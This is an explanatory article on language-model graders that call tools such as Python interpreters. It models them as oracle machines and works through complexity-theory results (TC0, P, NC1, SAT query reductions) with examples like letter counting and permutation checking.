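# Language model graders that call tools, described as oracle machines

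## What is an oracle machine, and how does it describe a grader that calls tools?

A language model grader is a language model that judges the output of another system, such as an answer to a question, a program or a proof. Developers use graders to score models on benchmarks, pick the best of several answers, and supply the reward when they train a model. Many graders now call tools while they judge. They run code or tests, query a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly), or submit a proof to Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs.

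An oracle machine, a much older idea from the theory of computation, is an abstract computer that can send a question to an outside device, the oracle, and receive the answer in a single step, however much work the answer would otherwise take. Theorists use it to find out which problems would become easy if some other problem could be solved in one step. A grader with tools is similarly a limited system that exchanges text with an outside device that is stronger on some kinds of question. The comparison is useful mainly because it separates whether the tool's answer is correct from whether the verdict the grader bases on it is correct.

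### A grader that counts letters

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a grader called TIR-Judge to write and run Python code while it compares candidates, the outputs being judged. In one of their examples, a user asks for a letter to a friend who recently moved away. It must be in English and entirely in capitals, and the letter O must appear at least 40 times. The grader must choose the better of two candidates, A and B.

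Qwen3-8B, the starting model for the 8B version of TIR-Judge, attempts this in text alone. It counts the Os in each candidate phrase by phrase and gets 23 for A and 20 for B, so by its totals both fail. However, the thirteen partial counts it lists for A add up to 26. It also passes B on capitals, although B contains some lower case. It then writes that B has more Os than A, in the same sentence as the figures 20 and 23, and chooses B.

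TIR-Judge writes a few lines of Python instead. The program counts the capital Os in each candidate and compares the candidate with an upper-case copy of itself. Its output gives 58 Os for A and 60 for B, and shows that only A is all capitals. TIR-Judge correctly chooses A.

The capitals test decided the case, and it ran only because the model included it in the program. The counts gave no reason to prefer A, since both candidates were well over the threshold of 40 Os and B had more. A grader that treated more Os as better would have chosen B. The program did not check whether the text was English or whether it read like a letter to a friend. The interpreter also doesn't account for the whole difference between the two graders, because TIR-Judge had been trained with reinforcement learning on judging tasks. This is a single example selected for the paper, though the paper also reports benchmark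 gains of up to 7.7% over text-only graders in pairwise comparisons.

### The machine and its oracle

Alan Turing introduced oracle machines in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). He supposed that a computer had access to "a kind of oracle" for a class of arithmetical problems that no ordinary machine can solve in general. When the computer reaches a special configuration, it passes the formula on its tape to the oracle and continues in one of two further configurations, depending on the answer. Turing said only one thing about the nature of the oracle, which is that it cannot be a machine.

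A grader's tools, such as Python and Lean, are ordinary programs. A computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate them, so access to them adds nothing to what is computable in principle. Access can change how much time or memory an answer takes, which is the subject of complexity theory. Cook (1971) introduced the "query machine" to that field. The machine writes a string on a query tape, then enters a "yes" state or a "no" state depending on whether the string belongs to a fixed set. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a machine that is closer to a grader that calls tools. It may have several named oracles, each with its own query tape and answer tape, and an answer may be any string. In one transition, the answer overwrites the answer tape and the machine resumes.

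The parts correspond as follows.

| Oracle machine | Grader with tools | Letter-counting case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The language model | TIR-Judge |
| Input | The task and the candidates | The user's request, with A and B |
| Oracle | The tool | The Python interpreter |
| Query | The exact text that goes to the tool | The short program |
| Answer | The text that comes back | Two counts and two truth values |
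| Computation | The transcript of reasoning, code and output | The checks the model lists, the program, the printed results |
| Output | The verdict | "A" |

Xu and colleagues write the transcript as a sequence r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂ and so on. In round k the model reads everything so far and produces reasoning rₖ and code cₖ. The interpreter I returns oₖ = I(cₖ), and all three join the transcript. The output depends only on the code, not on the user's request or the model's reasoning, so on this definition the interpreter can count letters only in text that the code contains. If the model miscopied a candidate into the code, the interpreter would return an exact count for the wrong text.

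The definition idealises a real grader in a few ways. It counts each oracle query as one step, however long a real tool would take to answer. The oracle also answers every query, whereas a real interpreter may crash or run out of time. Finally, a classical machine follows a fixed table of moves, while a language model samples its next words from a probability distribution, so the closest formal match is a probabilistic oracle machine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the standard condition for such a machine to decide a question: it must accept with probability above 2/3 whenever the true answer is yes, and below 1/3 whenever it is no. A grader is not guaranteed to meet this condition, so its error rate has to be measured.

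### Five stages of a judgement

A tool-assisted judgement runs through routing, encoding, execution, reading and the final verdict. The letter-counting case has all of them.

Routing is deciding whether to call a tool and which one to call. TIR-Judge called Python for a request with many constraints that could be checked by counting. In training, Xu and colleagues discouraged tool calls on prompts about safety or general helpfulness by giving the reward for correct format only when the grader answered without a tool.

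Encoding turns the informal question into a query that the tool accepts. The user asked for "the letter o", and the program counted only capital Os. This makes no difference for A, but B is partly in lower case, so the count leaves out any small o. A model that converted the text to one case first would have sent a slightly different query. Both queries give the same verdict here, but they might not for a candidate close to the threshold.

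Execution is the tool's own work on the query, and it is the only stage treated as error-free in the oracle description.

The model reads the tool's output and draws a conclusion about the candidate. The interpreter only printed 60, and the model concluded that this is at least 40 and that B therefore passes on this point. Sometimes the model does not see the full output. When code fails, TIR-Judge's training set-up cuts the message down to the last line of the error.

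The final verdict combines the conclusions with everything that no tool checked. A satisfies both of the tested constraints and B breaks one, so A wins, provided that A is also acceptable as an English letter. The text-only grader made a separate error at this stage when it judged the smaller of two numbers to be the larger. An interpreter would have corrected the counts, but the definition of an oracle doesn't prevent the machine from making the same mistake with 58 and 60.

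### P, NP, TC0 and reductions

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check even when it was hard to find. Candidates often resemble witnesses, which is one reason to hope that a grader can be weaker than the system it judges. Every problem in P is also in NP. The conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P remains unproved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computational Complexity Theory* reports that many regard it as the most fundamental conjecture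 in theoretical computer science.

TC0 is a far smaller class. It holds the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, a polynomial number of gates, and gates that can take a majority vote over their inputs. Theorists compare it with a single pass through a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, because such a pass also has a fixed number of layers. Whether a text contains at least 40 Os is a threshold question, which a shallow circuit with majority gates can answer easily, so Qwen3-8B's miscount is no evidence that letter counting lies beyond TC0.

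A reduction answers one question by turning it into queries about another. In the classic example, Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* shows that a polynomial-time machine can solve every problem in NP if it has an oracle for tautologies, the logical formulas that are true under every assignment of truth values. The machine translates its question into a formula F that can be made true exactly when the answer is yes. F can be made true exactly when its negation is not a tautology, so the machine sends the negation to the oracle and reverses the reply. If the machine failed to reverse it, every verdict would be wrong even though the oracle was right, which in a grader would be an error of reading.

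Reductions differ in how they may use the oracle:

- With one query, in the strict form that theorists call a many-one reduction, the machine computes a single query f(x) from its input x and adopts the oracle's answer unchanged. In symbols, x belongs to A if and only if f(x) belongs to B. Cook's reversal already goes beyond this form.
- With several parallel queries, the machine fixes all its queries before it receives any answer, and then combines the answers by a rule. TIR-Judge's program is close to this. It bundles four small checks into one call, and the verdict depends on the four results together.
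- With adaptive queries, each query may depend on earlier answers. A grader that runs a test, finds a failure and writes a narrower test to locate the fault is working adaptively. The loop in TIR-Judge permits this, but training discourages long chains: a correct judgement that takes more than three calls, or runs faulty code, forfeits nine tenths of the reward.

A reduction may also depend on a promise, a condition that the query must meet for the oracle's answer to be meaningful. A promise problem divides inputs into those where the answer must be yes, those where it must be no, and the rest, on which the oracle may return anything. TIR-Judge's capitals test has an unstated promise of this kind. It checks whether a text is identical to its own upper-case copy, so an empty text, a row of digits or a page of Chinese also passes. Passing shows that the text is written in capitals only if it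 contains letters that have both upper and lower case. Otherwise Python still prints "True" without warning, so the model must either check the condition itself or assume that it holds.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box whose answers are correct by definition. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever determines what a program should output, such as a written specification, an older version of the program that people trust, or a person who looks at the screen.

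In the letter-counting case, the two senses of "oracle" apply to different things. The Python interpreter is an oracle in the complexity theorist's sense. It correctly returns 58, but whether 58 is enough depends on the user's request, as the model understands it. The whole grader is a fallible test oracle for the system that wrote the letters. Xu and colleagues use "oracle answer" for the reference label they score the grader against during training, which is close to the engineer's sense. They call the interpreter by its ordinary name.

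The ambiguity of "oracle" can mislead. A grader's oracle gives the right answer to whatever query the model wrote, but someone who hears that a grader has an oracle may suppose that it supplies the right verdict. It seems best to use "oracle" only for the black box, and "specification" or "reference answer" for what defines a correct result.

### Which part is the oracle?

Even within complexity theory, authors do not agree on which part of an AI system should be the oracle. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the machine is a set of instructions in natural language, and the oracle is human judgement together with any other outside feedback, such as search results, sensor readings and the outputs of API calls (requests to other software). They study debate, in which two models argue before a much weaker verifier, so human answers are the scarce resource they want to count. Holland, Zhu and Xue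 (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use the same oracle but make its answers random, so sending the same query twice gives two independent draws. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) likewise gives human judgement and an external database such as the web as examples. Grouping human raters with APIs does no harm in a theorem that treats the oracle as a black box. In a description of a grader, it hides important differences, since a proof checker should return the same answer to the same proof every time and a rater may not.

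Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, reverses these roles, making an ordinary program the machine and the AI system the oracle. The oracle has a probability distribution over responses for each query string q, and each call counts as one step for the program. Tokens, the small units of text that language models process, have a price of α each when sent and β each when received. The token complexity of a task is the lowest expected cost at which any such machine reaches an average score of at least θ. Wang proves that this cost never falls as θ rises, and that it is convex, so each further gain in quality costs at least as much per unit as the one before. A language model can also act as a grader in this framework, but it is outside the machine and is one of several ways to compute the score.

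Wang also asks when repetition makes such an oracle reliable. If it answers every yes-or-no query correctly with probability at least 1/2 + η, and repeated calls are independent, then a majority vote over n calls errs with probability at most e^(−2η²n). With η = 0.1 and 200 calls, that is below 2%. Wang holds that language models fail this condition because they are open-ended systems with no fixed criterion of correctness. This reason is not quite convincing, since the condition already presupposes a yes-or-no measure of quality, and a letter count has a fixed criterion. The conclusion may well be right for another reason, which is that the condition covers every query. A single query that the model usually gets wrong breaks it, and on that query a larger vote makes an error more likely. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (2026) loosens Wang's model differently,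 by letting the distribution of responses depend on the earlier exchange as well as on the query.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) treats the tool as the oracle, as in the table above. In one of its proofs, the tool is an external memory, and the model sends it commands to read a symbol or move left or right. This oracle has a state, so the same "read" command can return different symbols at different times. Similarly, a Python session that keeps its variables between calls can return different results for the same code, unlike an oracle that is a fixed function of the query.

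Which part to treat as the oracle depends largely on which part is in control. When a fixed script sends each candidate to a language model and records the score, it is natural to follow Wang and treat the model as the oracle, so errors come from the oracle's answers. TIR-Judge decides whether to run code, what code to write and how to interpret the output, so it is the machine and the code interpreter is the oracle. The errors to look for are then in the machine's choice of when to run code, its translation of the question into code, its reading of the output and its verdict.

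## What can a grader check unaided, and what does one tool call add?

A language model generates each token with one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. A grader that reads a candidate and immediately answers "pass" or "fail" therefore computes in a fixed number of sequential steps, though it does a lot of work in parallel within each step. If it writes out its reasoning first, each reasoning token adds another pass that can build on the earlier tokens.

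### A single forward pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known limits. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that stores each number with about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, can decide only yes-or-no problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, has to average up to n numbers, and this takes majority gates. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, so a stack of a fixed number of layers does too.

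The limit depends on the assumption about precision. For an input of 100,000 tokens, log n is about 17 bits, close to the 16 bits many models use to store each number. If the number of bits stays constant while the input grows, the limit drops from TC0 to AC0, the class of circuits without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot decide whether more than half of the symbols in a string are ones.

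These are upper bounds, so an actual transformer might fall well short of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that, under one idealised kind of attention, transformers decide exactly the problems in uniform TC0 if they receive polynomially many blank tokens after the input, which give them more room for parallel work. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result for softmax attention, the kind real models use, and shows that neither greater width nor precision beyond log n bits adds expressive power. "Uniform" means that one simple procedure can construct the circuit or network for every input length. Without this condition, a designer could build the answer to an undecidable question into a separate network for each length. From here on, "TC0" means uniform TC0.

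Padded transformers match TC0 exactly, so they can also compute any reduction that TC0 circuits can. This lets them translate an input into a query for another device.

Much of a grader's routine work is in TC0, including counting, comparing a candidate with a reference string, and checking the product of two long integers. But this only means that a suitable network exists, and training may not produce it.

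### Reasoning before the verdict

Kolaitis and Sengupta also collect the results for transformers that write reasoning tokens before they answer, again with log n bits of precision:

| Reasoning tokens, for an input of length n | What the model can decide |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
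| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The lower two rows assume hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Softmax attention always gives the other positions some weight.

To solve problems in P, the model simulates a Turing machine step by step. For each step, its reasoning tokens record the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. The model has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. It adds up the earlier movements to find the head's position, looks back for the last step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. Because the model records every step, its reasoning grows at least as fast as the running time of the machine it simulates.

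### One call to an interpreter

Suppose instead that the grader stays within TC0 but can make one call to a tool that runs programs. Its query consists of a program p, some data x, and a row of t marks. The tool runs p on x for at most t steps and returns 1 if p accepts within that time, and 0 otherwise. The limit is written as a row of marks because a short number in ordinary digits could allow an exponentially long run.

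With this tool, the grader can decide every problem in P:

1. Take any problem A in P. Some program p_A decides it within a polynomial number of steps, say t(n) for inputs of length n.
2. On an input x of length n, the grader sends the query f(x) = (p_A, x, t(n) marks). The program is the same for every x, so the designer can build it into the grader. Every symbol of f(x) is either fixed in advance or a copy of one symbol of x, so a circuit of fixed depth can produce the whole query.
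3. The tool returns 1 exactly when p_A accepts x, which is exactly when x belongs to A.
4. The grader adopts this bit as its verdict.

The function f is therefore a many-one reduction.

The combination also stays within P. An ordinary computer can work out the grader's query in polynomial time, because TC0 lies inside P, so the query has polynomial length. The computer can then run the submitted program in time polynomial in the query's length, and therefore in n, and compute the verdict from the returned bit. The argument still holds with more calls, as long as the whole transcript stays polynomially long. TC0 with the interpreter therefore equals P.

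Whether the tool lets a grader decide more than it could in one pass is an open question. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 lies inside the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which lies inside P, and that nobody has proved either inclusion strict. If TC0 equalled P, a grader could in principle decide in one pass everything it can decide with the tool. Theorists generally believe that P is much larger than TC0, in which case the tool adds a great deal.

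In this proof, the language model only copies x next to a program that somebody else wrote, which a short script could do. The proof also uses a different grader for each problem A, with p_A already inside it, while a real grader usually reads the task in English and has to write the program itself. The theorem guarantees that a correct program exists but gives no reason to expect that the model will write it. The theorem also applies only where A is a definite set of strings. The capitals in the letter-counting case meet this condition, but "reads like a letter to a friend" doesn't define such a set until somebody decides which texts count.

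### Five cups and 100,000 moves

An example shows where the boundary of TC0 probably lies. Suppose a candidate solution to a puzzle lists 100,000 rearrangements of five cups in a row, which together are supposed to return the cups to their original order. Each line has five digits, which give the place each cup comes from. In the move 21345, for instance, the first two cups swap places and the others stay put. The grader has to decide whether the full list restores the original order.

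The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. A circuit can compose neighbouring moves in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, repeating until one move remains. This takes 17 rounds for 100,000 moves, and the number of rounds for n moves grows with log n. The problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n.

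It is also complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to it by a very simple translation. If TC0 contained it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, but theorists conjecture that they differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses this fact to show that, under the conjecture, a constant-depth transformer without reasoning steps cannot find where a chain of links ends. TC0 circuits are enough if the problem has four cups or fewer instead of five.

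In Python the check takes a few lines:

```
cups = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]
for line in open("moves.txt"):
    move = [int(d) - 1 for d in line.strip()]
    cups = [cups[i] for i in move]
print(cups == [0, 1, 2, 3, 4])
```

The program tracks only five numbers and reads each move once, so its running time is proportional to the length of the list.

The TC0 result concerns lists that grow without limit, so it does not prove that a network with 60 layers must fail at 100,000 moves. The 17 rounds of composition might fit into 60 layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies how the longest input a transformer can handle depends on its depth and on the problem.

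Even with the tool, the model must get the right convention from the task, because Python will correctly compute whichever version it is given. The digits here say where each cup comes from, but a different puzzle might use them to say where each cup goes. Under the first convention, the moves 21345, 13245 and 31245 return the cups to their original order. Under the second, the final order is 31245, so the claim that the cups return to their original order is false.

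### The cost of copying the input

The program above opens a file, but if the tool has access only to the query, as in the formal description of TIR-Judge, the grader must first copy all 100,000 moves into its code. Copying takes no computation in a circuit, but a language model writes its query one token at a time, so it needs at least 100,000 tokens to copy the moves, even if each move fits into one token.

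This weakens the case for the tool more than the derivation suggests. A grader that writes a 100,000-token query has made 100,000 forward passes, and in principle it could have used them to follow the cups itself, since a linear number of reasoning tokens is enough for any linear-time problem. Copying the moves into a query helps when the program runs for many more steps than the length of its input, or when the model copies more reliably than it calculates. The second condition is plausible for cups, but the copying has to be very accurate. If each move independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being miscopied, a copy of 100,000 moves is perfect only about 37% of the time. A single altered move always changes the final order, so it makes a true claim about that order come out false.

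If the query refers to a file containing the list of moves, the model doesn't have to reproduce them, and the query stays at five lines whether the list has a hundred moves or a billion. But the file must contain exactly the candidate under judgement, so whoever runs the grader has to save it there unaltered. In complexity theory, this kind of assumption about the input is called a promise. If the file holds an earlier draft, the tool's output will be correct for that draft but may be wrong for the candidate.

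*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) makes the point about token use in general terms, by considering which algorithms a model can carry out within a fixed token budget. If each exchange with the tool needs only a constant number of tokens, then for large enough inputs a model with the tool can execute algorithms that no text-only model can fit into the same budget. The cup program meets this condition when it reads the moves from a file. If the moves were pasted into the code, a long enough list would make the query exceed any fixed budget.

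### Tool calls and deeper transformers

A designer could also give the model more depth instead of a tool. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* considers models that repeat the block about log n times on an input of length n. These models can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The cup problem is a regular language because a machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can solve it. A tool call therefore lets a grader solve a problem that a single pass of fixed depth cannot, if the conjecture holds, but a looped model of this kind could solve it without the tool.

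In *Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande (2026) treat function calls as oracles in the classical sense. They claim that tool use is strictly more powerful than log-depth transformers "under similar resource bounds", but describe their separations as conditional. They also say their framework clarifies when tool access cannot exceed the power of log-depth models. In another result, on binary search by repeated queries, a constant-depth softmax transformer does all the work between queries.

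Svete and colleagues show that padded transformers with about log n loops decide exactly the problems in TC1, the analogue of TC0 with depth proportional to log n. TC1 also lies inside P, and nobody has proved that it is smaller. A grader with the polynomial-time interpreter from the derivation above is therefore strictly stronger than such a transformer if and only if TC1 differs from P. The natural test case is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which the interpreter can do gate by gate. If TC1 contained this problem, it would contain all of P.

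A sufficiently powerful oracle gives a strict separation without any conjecture. Problems in TC1 need only about (log n)² memory, and some problems solvable in polynomial memory provably need more. An oracle for the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory is therefore enough, but no known program could solve those problems in reasonable time. At the other extreme, a tool that computes only TC0 functions adds nothing to a padded transformer that makes one call.

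### Tools as memory

A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so its working memory grows with the text. State space models, an alternative architecture, compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, which makes them more efficient on long texts. Their main bottleneck is memory, so the benefit of a tool that stores information is easier to see in them.

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, treat such a model as a machine with B bits of internal state and therefore at most 2^B configurations. Without tools it recognises only regular languages. The same is true when it calls a tool with a finite set M of possible states, because a larger machine can simulate both by tracking the pair (s, m), where s is the model's state and m the tool's. Wherever the original model would send a command, the larger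 machine looks up the reply and updates both parts. This needs at most about log₂|M| extra bits.

The result requires that the tool accepts a finite set of commands and that a finite-state process sets the tool's starting state from the input. Zubić and colleagues point out that otherwise even a single bit of tool memory could already hold the answer to an undecidable question about the input.

Finite tools can still be useful. The quantity log₂|M| is the tool's memory in bits. A sandbox with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) states, so a model that absorbed it would need about eight billion more bits, plus the rules for updating them. Every physical computer is finite in this sense. The theorem places a pocket calculator and a large server in the same category because it concerns which functions are computable on inputs of unlimited length, but the difference between them matters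 a lot for a grader.

A model with a fixed number of states can simulate any Turing machine if its tool is an unbounded tape. Zubić and colleagues put the input on the tape and let the model read the symbol under a head, overwrite it, or move the head one cell left or right. To simulate a step, the model reads a symbol, looks up the machine's rule for that symbol and the current state, writes the new symbol and moves the head. The model's own memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and symbols in the simulated machine.

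Zubić and colleagues give an example close to a common grading task, in which the model must decide whether two n-bit strings, such as a reference answer and a candidate, are equal. A fixed-memory model without tools needs at least 2^n states. With fewer, two different reference strings would leave it in the same state before it read the candidate, so it would give the same verdict for both, although the candidate can equal only one of them. With the tape, one small controller works for every n because it can move back and forth between the strings, comparing one bit at a time. The bound doesn't apply to a transformer, which can attend to both strings at once, and Zubić and colleagues leave transformers as controllers to future work. They also don't address whether training would find such a controller.

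*To Infinity and Beyond* provides some evidence about training on tasks where the number of likely outputs grows with the size of the problem, such as adding longer and longer numbers. A model with fixed memory eventually fails at these tasks if it can only reason in text or make a single tool call, because a finite state can produce only finitely many different outputs. With repeated calls to an external memory and suitable training examples, it can learn any computable task of this kind and keep solving it at lengths beyond its training data. One call was enough in the derivation for P because the grader had only one bit to return. The theorem's limit on long outputs does not apply to a grader that returns only "pass" or "fail", but the equality bound does.

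In the experiments, the models learned from artificial transcripts that used a memory tool to carry out the right algorithm step by step. Mamba, a state space model, trained on additions of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A transformer with the same training did not get far beyond the lengths it had seen. For multiplication by a one-digit number, with up to ten digits in training, Mamba reached 100% accuracy at 1,000 digits, while the transformer Pythia reached 79% at 20 digits and 5% or less at the longer lengths tested. Mamba extended its training range much less on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. After training with up to eight disks, it solved 49% of twelve-disk puzzles in the best of ten runs.

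A coding task gave a less artificial test. Pythia and Mamba learned from about 100,000 transcripts of an agent repairing programs of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small programs. On larger ones, Mamba kept its accuracy better if the transcripts showed an agent that ran the code, changed a few files and ran it again. It failed on larger programs if the transcripts showed an agent that printed all the files once and then wrote every change.

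These experiments show that interactive tools can make a learned procedure work on much longer problems, at least for models with fixed memory. But the researchers supplied the procedure in most of the tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether a grader would choose a suitable one by itself.

### Does long reasoning make the tool unnecessary?

A sceptic can accept the derivation and still doubt that the tool matters. A transformer with polynomially many reasoning tokens can already solve exactly the problems in P, and the interpreter gives P as well. Current models routinely reason at length before they answer, and hardly anyone would use a grader that could not reason. On this view, comparing a tool with a single forward pass exaggerates the tool's benefit.

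The objection is correct about complexity classes. A tool that runs polynomial-time programs expands the class of problems a grader can decide only if the grader's reasoning is short. But a problem's membership in P shows only that a grader could solve it in polynomial time if every step were right, and it doesn't distinguish slow polynomial computations from fast ones.

Suppose the grader follows the five cups in text and makes an error in one step out of 10,000, independently each time. The probability that it gets all 100,000 steps right is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.00005. The probability of having made no errors falls below one half after about 7,000 steps. To get through the whole list without an error 99% of the time, the grader would need an error rate of about one in ten million.

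In this task, an error in the middle of the calculation changes the verdict unless a later error cancels it, because every move is reversible and two different arrangements stay different when the same moves follow. If errors leave the cups in an effectively random order, the grader will report that they are out of place 119 times out of 120. It will therefore reject nearly every candidate, correct or wrong, so a test set made up mostly of wrong candidates would make it look accurate.

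The assumption of independent errors may be too pessimistic, because a model can check its work and several runs can be compared, or too optimistic, because errors can become more frequent as the text grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more frequent errors in longer text. It considers a single softmax transformer with L layers that must handle inputs of every length. Changing one token in an input of length n changes the model's output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, because attention spreads over more positions as n grows. For long enough inputs, the change is too small to preserve any fixed margin between the best next token and its rivals.

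This applies to the cups, where changing one move among 100,000 reverses the correct verdict. Qiao and colleagues' theorem implies that no single transformer of this type can decide the problem at every length with a fixed margin of confidence, even with unlimited precision and reasoning tokens. The theorem doesn't contradict the result for P, which uses hard attention and so can put its full weight on one position. The constants in the bound depend on the model, and the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

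Qiao and colleagues also prove that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot reproduce certain computations with infinitely many outputs, such as arithmetic on expressions of any length. But an agent that calls such transformers in a loop, along with a memory and simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine. Many grading tasks involve this kind of arithmetic, though the verdict itself has only two values.

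The interpreter leaves the model fewer steps in which it can make an error. If the cup program takes about 100 tokens and the model makes one fatal error per 10,000 tokens, it writes the program correctly about 99% of the time. Ordinary code then runs the 100,000 updates, usually in well under a second. If the list had only ten moves, the tool would offer no advantage at the same error rate, because following the moves in text would take fewer steps than writing the program.

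## How many tool calls does a check need, and what changes when the tool is a black box?

One call to an interpreter is enough for any problem in P because the interpreter runs whatever program the grader sends. Many tools are less flexible. An optimisation service may report only whether a solution of a given quality exists, and a search engine returns only pages that match a phrase. With tools like these, the grader may have to split a check into several queries. The number of queries depends partly on whether the grader can read each answer before writing the next query.

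### Finding an optimum with yes-or-no answers

Suppose the task is to find the most valuable load of parcels that fits into a van, and the load's value is a whole number of euros between 1 and 1,000,000. The grader has a tool that only answers questions of the form "Is the optimum at least k?"

Binary search keeps a range of possible values and asks about its middle. The first query uses k = 500,001. A yes leaves the values from 500,001 to 1,000,000, and a no leaves those from 1 to 500,000. Each further answer halves the range, and 20 queries always find the optimum because 2^20 is 1,048,576, which is more than the 1,000,000 possible values. No strategy can guarantee success with 19 queries, because 19 yes-or-no answers form only 524,288 different patterns.

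This search is adaptive, since each threshold depends on the earlier answers. If the grader had to write all its queries in advance, it would need every threshold from 2 to 1,000,000. Without the query for some k, it could not tell an optimum of k from one of k − 1. There are also compromises, in which the grader sends a batch of queries, reads the answers and sends another batch:

| Rounds | Queries in each round | Total queries |
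|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

If each call takes three seconds and the service can run a whole batch at once, the two-round search takes six seconds and the adaptive search takes a minute. But the adaptive search is much cheaper if the service charges per call.

In the binary-search result of Tiwari and colleagues, a constant-depth transformer is enough because the model has little to do between calls. The search takes about log B(n) queries, where B(n) bounds the possible values of the optimum. If the values run from 0 to 2^20 − 1, for example, the answers, written as ones and zeros, are the binary digits of the optimum from left to right. The next threshold consists of the digits found so far, followed by a 1 and then zeros, so the model only has to copy its earlier answers and fill in the rest.

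A grader often doesn't need the search, because the candidate already states an optimum. If the stated optimum is 734,210 euros, the grader can ask whether the true optimum is at least 734,210 and whether it is at least 734,211. The claim is correct if the first answer is yes and the second is no, and the grader can send both queries at once. If the candidate also lists the parcels, the grader can confirm that they fit and add up their values, so it only needs to make the second query. It needs the search only to measure how far a wrong claim is from the optimum, for example to give partial credit.

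### Parallel and adaptive calls to an NP oracle

A similar exchange rate holds for a much wider range of questions when the oracle solves SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true. A machine can translate any question in NP into a SAT query, as in Cook's reduction. In *On Truth-Table Reducibility to SAT and the Difference Hierarchy over NP*, Buss and Hay (1987) proved that a polynomial-time machine that sends polynomially many SAT queries in parallel can decide exactly the same problems as one that sends about log n queries adaptively. They note that Klaus Wagner obtained many of their results independently.

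Replacing adaptive queries with parallel ones is the easier direction. A machine that makes 10 adaptive queries can receive at most 2^10 sequences of answers. It can simulate its own run for every sequence and list each query that might come up, which gives at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 queries. It sends them all at once and follows the branch that matches the real answers. With c log n adaptive queries, the list has about n^c entries, which is polynomial in n.

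The other direction uses the census technique, which Jenner and Torán's *Computing Functions with Parallel Queries to NP* credits to Hemachandra. Suppose the machine has to query the oracle about 1,000 formulas and then combine the answers into a verdict.

1. It first finds out how many of the formulas can be made true. It runs a binary search with queries of the form "can at least j of these formulas be made true?" A yes has a short witness, namely j of the formulas with a suitable assignment for each, so this is a question in NP. There are 1,001 possible counts, and 10 queries find the right one, k.
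2. It then asks one more question: "are there k of these formulas, each with an assignment that makes it true, such that the machine accepts if it takes these as the yes answers and all the others as no?" Only k formulas can be made true, so any k formulas with valid assignments must be the right ones. The oracle's answer is the verdict.

Eleven queries have replaced 1,000. The machine needs the count of yes answers because an assignment proves that a formula can be made true, but no comparably short proof is known for formulas that cannot. Once the machine has the count, finding assignments for that many formulas also shows that the rest cannot be made true.

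Buss and Hay also prove that any constant number of parallel rounds can be reduced to one, even though each later round can use the answers from earlier ones. Their proof keeps a separate count for each round. If the number of rounds can grow with the input, the machine can decide everything that polynomially many adaptive queries can, but nobody has proved whether that is more than one round can decide.

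### What the theorem means for a call budget

The theorem does not show that a grader can usually replace 1,000 calls with 11. The last query contains all 1,000 formulas and a description of how the grader would combine the answers. A solver that handles each formula quickly may run out of time on this combined query, though the oracle model counts each query as one step. To make the replacement, the grader also needs a tool that accepts arbitrary questions in NP. A service that looks up one citation at a time can't check in one call whether at least 500 citations in a list exist.

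Jenner and Torán show that the equivalence still holds for outputs of about log n bits, such as the number of formulas that can be made true. They also show that if it held for longer outputs, such as a list of which formulas can be made true, SAT could be solved in time 2^(n^O(1/log log n)), a large improvement on known methods. A grader that returns "pass" or "fail" may therefore need far fewer calls than one that reports on every item.

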